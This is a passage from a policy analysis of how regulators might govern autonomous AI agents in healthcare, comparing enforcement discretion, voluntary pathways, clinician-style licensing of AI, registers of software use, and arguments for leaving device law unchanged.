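In *Overcoming regulatory barriers to the implementation of AI agents in healthcare* (2025), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, Oscar Freyer, Stephen Gilbert and two colleagues have the opposite worry. They think device law was written for narrow, static products and will keep useful agents out of hospitals. TU Dresden's *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025) orders their proposals by how soon regulators could adopt them.

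Regulators could begin by extending enforcement discretion to some agents, or by creating a class of systems that serve a medical purpose but fall outside traditional device law. In the medium term, they could offer voluntary alternative pathways. A developer would enter the market with less evidence, supply data on real-world performance, and move to the ordinary route if problems arose with the agent. In the long term, an agent could train as a doctor does and gain autonomy only after showing that it performs safely. The four authors regard the voluntary and adaptive pathways as the most realistic. They see sandboxes like the AI Airlock as useful for testing, but think they take too much of regulators' time to work at scale.

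Enforcement discretion is the quickest of these remedies and has the clearest drawback. *Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance* describes FDA's version as effectively a waiver of all its requirements, including registration, and notes that FDA gave little detail on how closely it watches the exempted market. For an agent that places orders, this approach would remove the incident reports that regulators need most.

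All the proposals would help a company that wants approval but finds the process too slow or rigid. Except for the separate category, they do little about a vendor that doesn't want to be regulated. Such a vendor already avoids the requirements that enforcement discretion would waive, and it would gain nothing by volunteering data. The separate category could reach this vendor because lawmakers could define it by where people use a product and attach a few duties, such as naming a contact and reporting serious incidents.

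Chua and colleagues try to supply the missing incentive for consumer health assistants. They propose a graduated "on-ramp" that begins with pilots of low-risk administrative tasks and continues through light certification. Only assistants on the ramp would get access to public health records, reimbursement and funded services. One coauthor is the chief medical officer of Heidi Health, an AI scribe company with an interest in how the scheme is designed. The incentive would work badly for browser agents because, unlike a chatbot that needs a data connection to reach records, they need only a login, which a clinic can quickly provide. The restriction would have to apply at the hospital, as a rule about which software may use staff logins.

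### Licensing AI as a clinician

In 2025 the American scholar Eric Bressman proposed that regulators license and supervise generative AI in healthcare as they do clinicians. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel developed the idea in *JAMA* in April 2026 for AI that carries out plans without human supervision. Bergman and Bressman explained it to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

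Under the proposal, an AI system would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, and on any relevant specialist examination. It would then work under supervision in a clinic, with human clinicians reviewing its cases. If it did well enough, it would get a licence for defined work in that setting, such as taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing. The licence would expire after a year or two. Congress would set up an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, and its certificates would bind the states.

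The examination is the weakest part. Language models already do very well on medical questions, but using a real record system takes a different skill, and the agents in MedCUA-Bench nearly always failed at it. No written examination would have predicted that. The supervised period is more useful because it tests the system where it will work. Updates are a problem here, as they are for the gradual progression that the National Commission discussed, so the licence would have to name a version or require the vendor to repeat some of the tests.

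Licensing has one advantage over every test based on claims, because it can apply regardless of the vendor's marketing. The law forbids unlicensed people to prescribe, whatever they call themselves, and a similar rule for AI could forbid a hospital to let an unlicensed system carry out task 8. Bergman makes the related argument that the June executive order on frontier models provides for review of the model, whereas clinical risk arises in deployment. He also wants hospitals to validate tools on their own patients and run their own systems for reporting harm, without waiting for Congress.

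Congress has considered a simpler step, the Healthy Technology Act, a bill from early 2025 that would recognise AI systems as practitioners eligible to prescribe, according to *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026). The paper recommends stronger conditions for autonomous agents. A human should have to step in before high-risk or irreversible actions, and the system should record who that person was. For the clinic, this would turn task 8 back into task 7 for dangerous drugs and leave the rest automatic. Somebody would have to draw up the list of dangerous drugs and keep it current.

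### Oversight of all software used in care

Delegates at the AI Airlock workshop also liked the idea of a light system covering every product used in healthcare, whether or not it is a device. It would make products and their intended uses visible without requiring a full quality system. In its account of the Airlock's second phase, the MHRA recommends exploring governance across the whole health system, and the National Commission's model of shared responsibility is consistent with that recommendation.

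This proposal comes closest to covering the five gaps because it could start from how the agent is used rather than from the product. A hospital would enter "general browser agent, sorts blood results, respiratory clinic" in a register, name the person responsible, and report serious incidents to the same place. A regulator could then see, for example, that forty hospitals sort results with the same agent and that three have reported a missed potassium result. It could also question the vendor, even without the power to treat the vendor as a manufacturer.

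The burden would fall on hospitals, and most heavily on small practices with no one to do the paperwork. A register also includes only what people declare, and slow registration may encourage staff to use agents in secret. The form would therefore need to take minutes, and the hospital would need to offer an approved agent that staff want to use.

### The case for leaving the test alone

There are reasonable grounds for leaving the definition of a device unchanged. Besides the arguments from legal certainty and clinical evaluation, some of the worst products, such as chatbots that call themselves doctors, already meet the definition, so regulators could achieve a good deal by enforcing it. FDA has justified its own discretion partly by saying that it frees staff for the products that need attention. A regulator that had to examine every general agent would have less time for software that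 reads head scans.

Comparisons with human work also weaken the case for reform. Fox and colleagues used a strict AI-based audit to check 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the consultation transcripts. Every note contained at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. These counts may overstate the errors, because the audit was strict and a short note can properly leave things out. Still, an agent that omits an allergy from one summary in a thousand may be replacing a process that omits it more often, and a rule that keeps the agent out would then harm patients.

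This is a good argument against treating every general agent as a device, but it is less persuasive against incident reporting or a register of uses, which would not stop anyone using an agent. It also assumes that agents in real clinics do less harm than the staff they replace, which nobody has established. Most of the evidence on either side comes from simulations, old records and deliberately inserted errors. As long as no one has to report problems with software that is not a device, regulators will have trouble finding out whether they were right to leave it unregulated.
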